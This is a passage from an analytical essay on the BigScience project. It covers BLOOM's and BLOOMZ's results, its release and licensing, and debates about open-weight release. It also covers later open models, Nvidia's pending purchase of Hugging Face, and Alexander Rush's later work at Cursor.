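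By this formula, BLOOM's 25 billion repeated tokens were worth nearly as much as new ones. The formula also weakens the argument that ROOTS was too small. Just under three passes through ROOTS would have supplied a trillion tokens, equivalent to about 960 billion new ones, which is close to what a 50-billion-parameter model needed. The BigScience team could not have known this in 2022. The estimate also comes from smaller models and English web text, so it may not hold for ROOTS. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) later used the formula to compare two kinds of language model.

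### How well BLOOM performed

Le Scao and colleagues tested BLOOM with prompts that people had written in PromptSource without tailoring them to the model. On SuperGLUE, a set of English language-understanding tasks, BLOOM generally did worse than OPT when the prompt had no worked example. With one example, it matched or beat OPT on all the tasks they ran. They conclude that multilingual training did not limit BLOOM's English performance without examples, but the results that support this come from the one-example tests. On most of the tasks, both models averaged close to chance.

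Translation results depended on both the language and the direction. The scores below use BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation on a scale up to 100. BLOOM's prompt included one example translation. M2M, a much smaller model with 615 million parameters, was trained specifically to translate.

| Direction | BLOOM | M2M |
|---|---|---|
| Swahili to English | 37.4 | 30.4 |
| English to Swahili | 20.5 | 26.9 |
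| Bengali to English | 29.9 | 22.9 |
| English to Yoruba | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| Swahili to Yoruba | 1.3 | 1.3 |

BLOOM was often better at reading a language than at writing it, and its Yoruba was unusable. Le Scao and colleagues blame the small amount of training data, which they put at under 50,000 tokens each for Swahili and Yoruba. That figure must be a mistake, because their table lists 236 MB of Swahili and 90 MB of Yoruba, which is many millions of tokens. A shortage of data may still be the reason. On a standard English-French translation test, BLOOM's best score when given one example was 34.2, compared with 43.8 for M2M.

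BLOOM solved 15.5% of the problems in a standard programming test on the first attempt. GPT-NeoX, an open model with 20 billion parameters, solved 15.4%, and OpenAI's 12-billion-parameter Codex, which had extra training on code, solved 28.8%.

An outside comparison gave similar results. In *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), Liang and colleagues tested 30 models under the same conditions. According to Le Scao and colleagues' summary, BLOOM was about as accurate in English as the original GPT-3, the best English model of 2020, but less accurate than OPT and newer models from OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic. It was among the best on fairness and slightly more toxic than average. The tests were only in English, so they captured the drawbacks of multilingual training but not its benefits.

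### What prompted training added

After pretraining, the team applied the T0 method to BLOOM to produce BLOOMZ. They extended the P3 prompt collection to 83 datasets in 46 languages, called the result xP3, and fine-tuned BLOOM on 13 billion tokens of it, under 4% of the number used in pretraining.

In *Crosslingual Generalization through Multitask Finetuning*, Muennighoff, Wang and colleagues (2022) tested BLOOMZ on types of task left out of its prompted training, on which BLOOM itself had scored close to chance. The table gives average accuracy across languages with English prompts. It also includes mT0, a 13-billion-parameter model that had the same prompted training but a different base model.

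| Test | Guessing | BLOOMZ (176 billion) | mT0 (13 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| XNLI (inference) | 33 | 52.99 | 48.24 |
| XCOPA (sentence completion) | 50 | 72.52 | 81.40 |
| XStoryCloze (story endings) | 50 | 81.73 | 81.99 |
| XWinograd (coreference) | 50 | 60.07 | 70.49 |

The large improvement over BLOOM is the strongest link between BLOOM and the work Rush is known to have done. Even a version trained only on P3's English prompts did over 50% better than BLOOM at completing sentences across languages.

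Prompted training did not fix everything. BLOOMZ's XNLI score fell to 40.4 when the prompts were human translations instead of English, and its success rate in programming dropped from 15.5% to 12.1%. The comparison with mT0 also weakens the case for building so large a model, since mT0 did better on three of the four tests at about a thirteenth of the size. Muennighoff, Wang and colleagues attribute this to mT0's encoder-decoder design, its training to restore missing text, and its longer pretraining on a trillion tokens. They did not separate these causes, but the last is consistent with the finding that BLOOM was trained on too little text for its size.

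### What BigScience released

Hugging Face's *Introducing The World's Largest Open Multilingual Language Model* (2022) announced BLOOM on 12 July 2022 as the first multilingual model of its kind "trained in complete transparency". For the training process, this was close to the truth. The public could follow the training curves during the run and download intermediate versions of the model. In Hugging Face's *The Technology Behind BLOOM Training*, the engineers explained their methods because, they wrote, such knowledge usually stays hidden even when people debate the release of models. The release itself comprised:

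- the weights of BLOOM, five smaller versions (from 560 million to 7.1 billion parameters) and the BLOOMZ models
- the source code, including the tools for preparing the data
- a detailed log of the training run and its failures
- a model card, which describes the intended uses and known limitations
- 223 of the 498 components of ROOTS

The data release was the least complete. Licences, privacy risks and agreements with the owners prevented the team from distributing the other 275 components. Some of these restrictions followed from BigScience's principles, because it had asked owners such as *Le Monde* for permission to use their text within the project, which did not necessarily include permission to pass it on. Researchers could apply to study the full corpus, but an outsider could not download everything and train BLOOM again.

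Anyone may use BLOOM free of charge, but the Responsible AI License forbids 13 kinds of use, and these restrictions also cover models derived from BLOOM, for example by fine-tuning. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open source, does not accept licences that restrict what software may be used for, so BLOOM's weights are open access but not open source in the strict sense. The source code is open source. The licensing section of the BLOOM paper places it under Apache 2.0, which has no such restrictions, although the abstract places it under the same licence as the model.

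## The case for open, collaborative research and how it has held up

The people behind BigScience defended open research on different grounds. Rush was mainly concerned with who could afford to train large models. The organisers wanted more people to have a say in how such models are made, and the T0 team defended releasing one model.

### An organisation between universities and companies

Rush made the argument to Potts in October 2022, three months after the release of BLOOM. He said that training a model with 176 billion parameters "might just be outside the scope of something academics can do", but that it was important for large companies not to be the only ones able to do it. An "intermediate organization" such as BigScience, he said, could bring together the necessary people and run the project.

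Potts thought that universities had the talent, or could develop it, and asked what was stopping them. Rush agreed about the talent and conceded that "there's no inherent reason why this couldn't be done in academia". Rush thought the obstacles were computing time and organisation. Besides its computing grant, BigScience had needed a large group to collect and check data, and many people to agree on which model to train and how much risk to take with it. Potts added that incentives mattered. Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models had at first planned to build something like GPT-3, then decided this was a poor use of its time. Potts said doctoral students should not spend their whole degree tending a training run.

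Rush asked whether Stanford should have tried anyway. Potts replied that somebody had to offer a counterweight when only OpenAI had such models, but that several open ones now existed, including BLOOM and EleutherAI's. This is a serious objection, because researchers need some large models they can inspect but may not need a new one every year.

Rush answered that the target kept moving. He said that every talk in the field now opened with a graph of rising parameter counts, and that Google's PaLM, which few outsiders could use, already seemed to behave in stranger ways than GPT-3. He asked whether some organisation would have to train "the next bigger model" every year to keep up. Potts suggested that the training data might matter as well as the size. Rush thought this made the problem harder, because an open project would then need both excellent data and the computing time.

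Rush left the question open, and BigScience could not settle it because its computing grant was a one-off and it had no staff or budget to train a successor to BLOOM. In 2022 BLOOM was about as accurate in English as GPT-3 had been in 2020. This shows that a temporary organisation can catch up once, but keeping up would take a permanent one.

Rush was also optimistic that somebody in a lab with a small budget could still find something radically new, an argument for open research that does not depend on keeping up with industry. That optimism led Rush to bet Jonathan Frankle, a Harvard professor, that the Transformer design would no longer dominate the field on 1 January 2027. By the time of the interview, Rush expected to lose. Teams that plan an enormous training run years ahead avoid untested designs, and hardware makers build their chips around the design that everyone uses, which makes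 the alternatives even harder to explore. Rush called industrial research remarkable but "extremely narrow".

This is a good argument for funding many small and varied projects, but a weaker one for BigScience. The project had a single full-size training run, so, like a company, it had to be cautious. For example, it kept the extra normalisation in BLOOM.

### Who has a say

The BLOOM paper argues that a few well-funded organisations controlled the large models, which shut out most researchers and most languages. Akiki and colleagues were more worried about people outside research, because companies trained their models without oversight from those "who stand to be hurt the most" by them. Text from the web underrepresents people with little internet access, even though it seems to be a neutral sample of the world, and a model trained on whatever is easiest to collect reproduces that imbalance.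 BigScience was meant as an alternative to the habit of "train first, ask questions later".

One objection is that wide participation is slow, and Akiki and colleagues themselves report much of the evidence for this. They preferred written discussion so that people could contribute at any hour, but found that live meetings conveyed nuances better, though these were hard to arrange with participants on every continent. Ideally, the data groups would have worked in sequence, agreeing on rules for governing the data before looking for sources, and preparing the text before analysing it. But the computing grant set the deadline for the corpus, so the groups did much of this work in parallel, "with more or less success".

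The ethical charter faced a similar difficulty. Its drafters wanted to let members from different cultures and professions rank the shared values differently without dismissing any of them. Few people joined in until a first draft existed. The organisers eventually used a questionnaire to adopt the final version. The questionnaire reached members who had no time for ethical debates, but it left less room to discuss individual points. A charter adopted this way has the support of more people than one written by a committee, though that support may not be much stronger.

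Participation also did less for the smaller languages than the organisers might have hoped, since BLOOM's Yoruba was unusable. Akiki and colleagues would reply that the model was only one of the aims. They wanted to avoid "helicopter research", in which a few institutions develop resources for a distant community but keep control and ownership. The organisers therefore approached grassroots groups, national libraries and universities before the goals were fixed, and allowed work that BLOOM did not need. At the hackathons, participants catalogued language resources useful to their own research, whether or not these suited the training corpus. The groups on biomedical and historical texts became separate projects.

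These are real benefits that a benchmark would not measure. But the account comes from the organisers, so it is better evidence of what they attempted than of what participants gained.

### Easy replication and permanent release

Sanh and colleagues defended releasing T0 by arguing that dozens of organisations could train such a model themselves, so withholding it would barely inconvenience those organisations and would mainly hurt researchers with little money. The team also trained the 3-billion-parameter version partly to help researchers with fewer resources.

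The claim was plausible because Google had already paid for the most expensive part of T0's training. The T0 team started from a released version of T5 that Google had trained on 1.1 trillion tokens, about three times as many as were used to train BLOOM. The team's own training was shorter and used donated computing credits. T0 is therefore good evidence that one released model lets other people do new research, but it does little to show that open research can do without large companies.

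The replication argument fits BLOOM less well. Few organisations could afford such a training run, so the release gave many people a model they could not have made themselves. That makes the release more useful both to honest researchers and to anyone with bad intentions. It is also permanent, because nobody can recall weights that others have copied, whereas a company that runs a model on its own servers can cut off an abusive user or withdraw the model. The restrictions in BLOOM's licence may deter a company with a reputation to protect, but they will not stop an anonymous user.

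Other people can also make a released model more capable. Rush gives a recent example in *A technical report on Composer 2*, a post about a coding model from Cursor, the software company where he now works. Cursor started from Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model made by the Chinese company Moonshot. It continued the pretraining on a mixture of text with a lot of code, then used reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts programming tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that succeeds. Reinforcement learning improved the model's best result out of several attempts as well as its average. The Cursor team takes this as a sign that the model was learning new ways to solve problems rather than only using the old ones more reliably. If so, tests of the original weights can underestimate how capable the model will become after others train it further.

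OpenAI tried to allow for this before it released the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025. Its researchers trained the larger model to be as capable as they could make it at dangerous biology and hacking, then tested the altered version. It still did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model, and was at most slightly better at biology than the open models already available. The result supports that release, but a stronger model would need a new test, and an attacker might find a better training method than the developer did.

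Open research has also produced a possible safeguard. In 2025 a group that included researchers from EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on data filtered to remove text relevant to biological weapons. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on such text without losing unrelated abilities, although they could still use dangerous information provided in the prompt. This kind of experiment requires control over the pretraining data, so it supports the case for open data more than the case for open weights alone.

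Companies that favour open weights present them as good for safety in general. In *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, Huang (2026) writes that open models let many organisations build on advanced capabilities without training every model from scratch, and that this is how AI can "advance safely" and strengthen cybersecurity. Huang runs Nvidia, which sells processors that many people use to run such models, and the announcement offers no evidence about safety. He is right that open models widen access, but this does not settle whether a given model is safe to release. The T0 team's defence applies best to models that others could match anyway, and is weaker the closer a model is to the frontier.

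### Open models in 2025 and 2026

Rush's question about the next bigger model now has a partial answer. Organisations still train large open-weight models, but the strongest come from Chinese companies and trail the best closed models by some months.

Cursor built Composer 2 from Kimi K2.5, a model with open weights. According to The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026), Composer 2 scored 61.3 on Cursor's own coding benchmark in March 2026, between Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at 58.2 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Thinking at 63.9. Cursor designed the test and did a great deal of further training, so the score does not measure Kimi K2.5 itself. But it shows that a company without its own frontier model could start from open weights and compete with firms that had one, at least on the tasks it cared about.

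For researchers, this is in some ways better and in others worse than what Rush hoped for in 2022. They have far stronger models to study than BLOOM, and no public body had to pay for the training. But they depend on companies that can stop releasing weights whenever their interests change, and they can't tell from the weights alone what text a model was trained on. The T0 team searched T5's pretraining data to check whether the model had seen the test questions, which is hard to do when the training text isn't released.

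A few projects publish much more. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit in Seattle, releases the training data, code and intermediate versions of its OLMo models along with the weights. Apertus, a Swiss public model, is closer to BLOOM in its aims. The universities EPFL and ETH Zurich built it with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre, released it in September 2025 and updated it in July 2026. The first release covered over a thousand languages, and about 40% of its training text was not in English. The team used publicly available text and published the scripts for preparing it, whereas BigScience could distribute fewer than half the components of ROOTS.

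Apertus also avoided BLOOM's main technical weakness. Its larger version has 70 billion parameters and learned from 15 trillion tokens:

15 trillion tokens ÷ 70 billion parameters ≈ 214 tokens per parameter

That is about a hundred times BLOOM's ratio. Apertus supports Rush's view that companies need not be the only ones to train large models, and it weakens the claim that academics cannot do it. Its makers are permanent institutions with paid staff and a national supercomputer, which BigScience lacked once its grant ran out.

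### Hugging Face and Nvidia

Rush also raised a worry with Potts about the software that open researchers share. Hugging Face, a startup, built many of the tools everyone used. "It's wonderful while we have them", Rush said, but the field needed a more sustainable way to maintain them. The same concern applied to PyTorch, the programming library on which much of the field relies, because it was run within Facebook by what Rush guessed was a small number of people. Rush was a Hugging Face researcher at the time, and BigScience had relied heavily on the company.

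Tech.eu's *Nvidia agrees to buy Hugging Face for $12.9BN, says report* (2026) carried the first news of Hugging Face's sale to Nvidia, an investor since 2023, on 27 August 2026. Huang confirmed the agreement on 3 September, at a price of $12,930,300,000. By then more than 18 million people were using Hugging Face to share over 3 million models. Huang promised that the platform would stay open to models from every developer, and that people could build on it and deploy models through it without Nvidia's processors.

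Stan (2026), in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*, writes that two people familiar with the matter told Reuters the US Justice Department was asking whether Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face would let it "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI" and use the platform to hurt rivals. The department declined to comment. The sale has not gone through. On 4 December 2026, EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026) reported that the companies still expected to complete it in the first half of 2027 if regulators approve. About $11.9 billion would go to Hugging Face's shareholders and up to $1 billion to a scheme for keeping its employees.

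Rush had worried about whether anyone would maintain the tools. A rich owner reduces that risk but creates another, because the main supplier of AI processors would own the service where its competitors' customers find their models. Open licences offer some protection, since anyone who dislikes the new owner can copy the libraries, T0 or BLOOM and host them elsewhere. Replacing the service itself, or the engineers who maintain it, would be much harder.

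### Rush's work since BigScience

Rush stayed at Hugging Face until 2024 and worked with colleagues there on Zephyr, an openly released chat model made by fine-tuning a model from the French company Mistral. According to the 2026 version of Rush's homepage, Rush helped start the Conference on Language Modeling in 2024, was a professor until 2026 and is now a researcher at Cursor, working on the later stages of training coding models.

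Cursor's models are commercial products, and the company has not released their weights. When the first one, Composer 1, came out in October 2025, Rush answered questions about it on Hacker News. Asked whether Cursor had fine-tuned an existing open model, he replied that "our primary focus is on RL post-training" (reinforcement learning after the initial training) and did not name a base model. In the blog post *Composer*, Willison (2025) called the answers on this point evasive. Rush was more direct about a rumour that an earlier Cursor model came from xAI's Grok, calling it "straight up untrue".

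The origin of Composer 2 became public in March 2026. The Decoder reported that Lee Robinson, a Cursor employee, said roughly a quarter of the pretraining came from the Kimi base. Moonshot did not object. In a statement quoted by Willison (2026), it said it was proud to have provided the foundation and that Cursor had access under an authorised commercial partnership. The next version, Composer 2.5, also starts from Kimi K2.5, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*.

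In his post on Composer 2, Rush names the base model and thanks the teams behind Kimi K2.5 and PyTorch, along with "the broader open-source community". He also introduces a detailed technical report on how Cursor trained the model, which is more than many companies publish. Composer 2 built on open work much as T0 had built on T5, except that the T0 team also released its model. The reply about Composer 1 was an employee's answer to a commercially sensitive question, and the Composer 2 post does not discuss whether companies should release their weights, so neither shows that Rush has changed his mind about open research.
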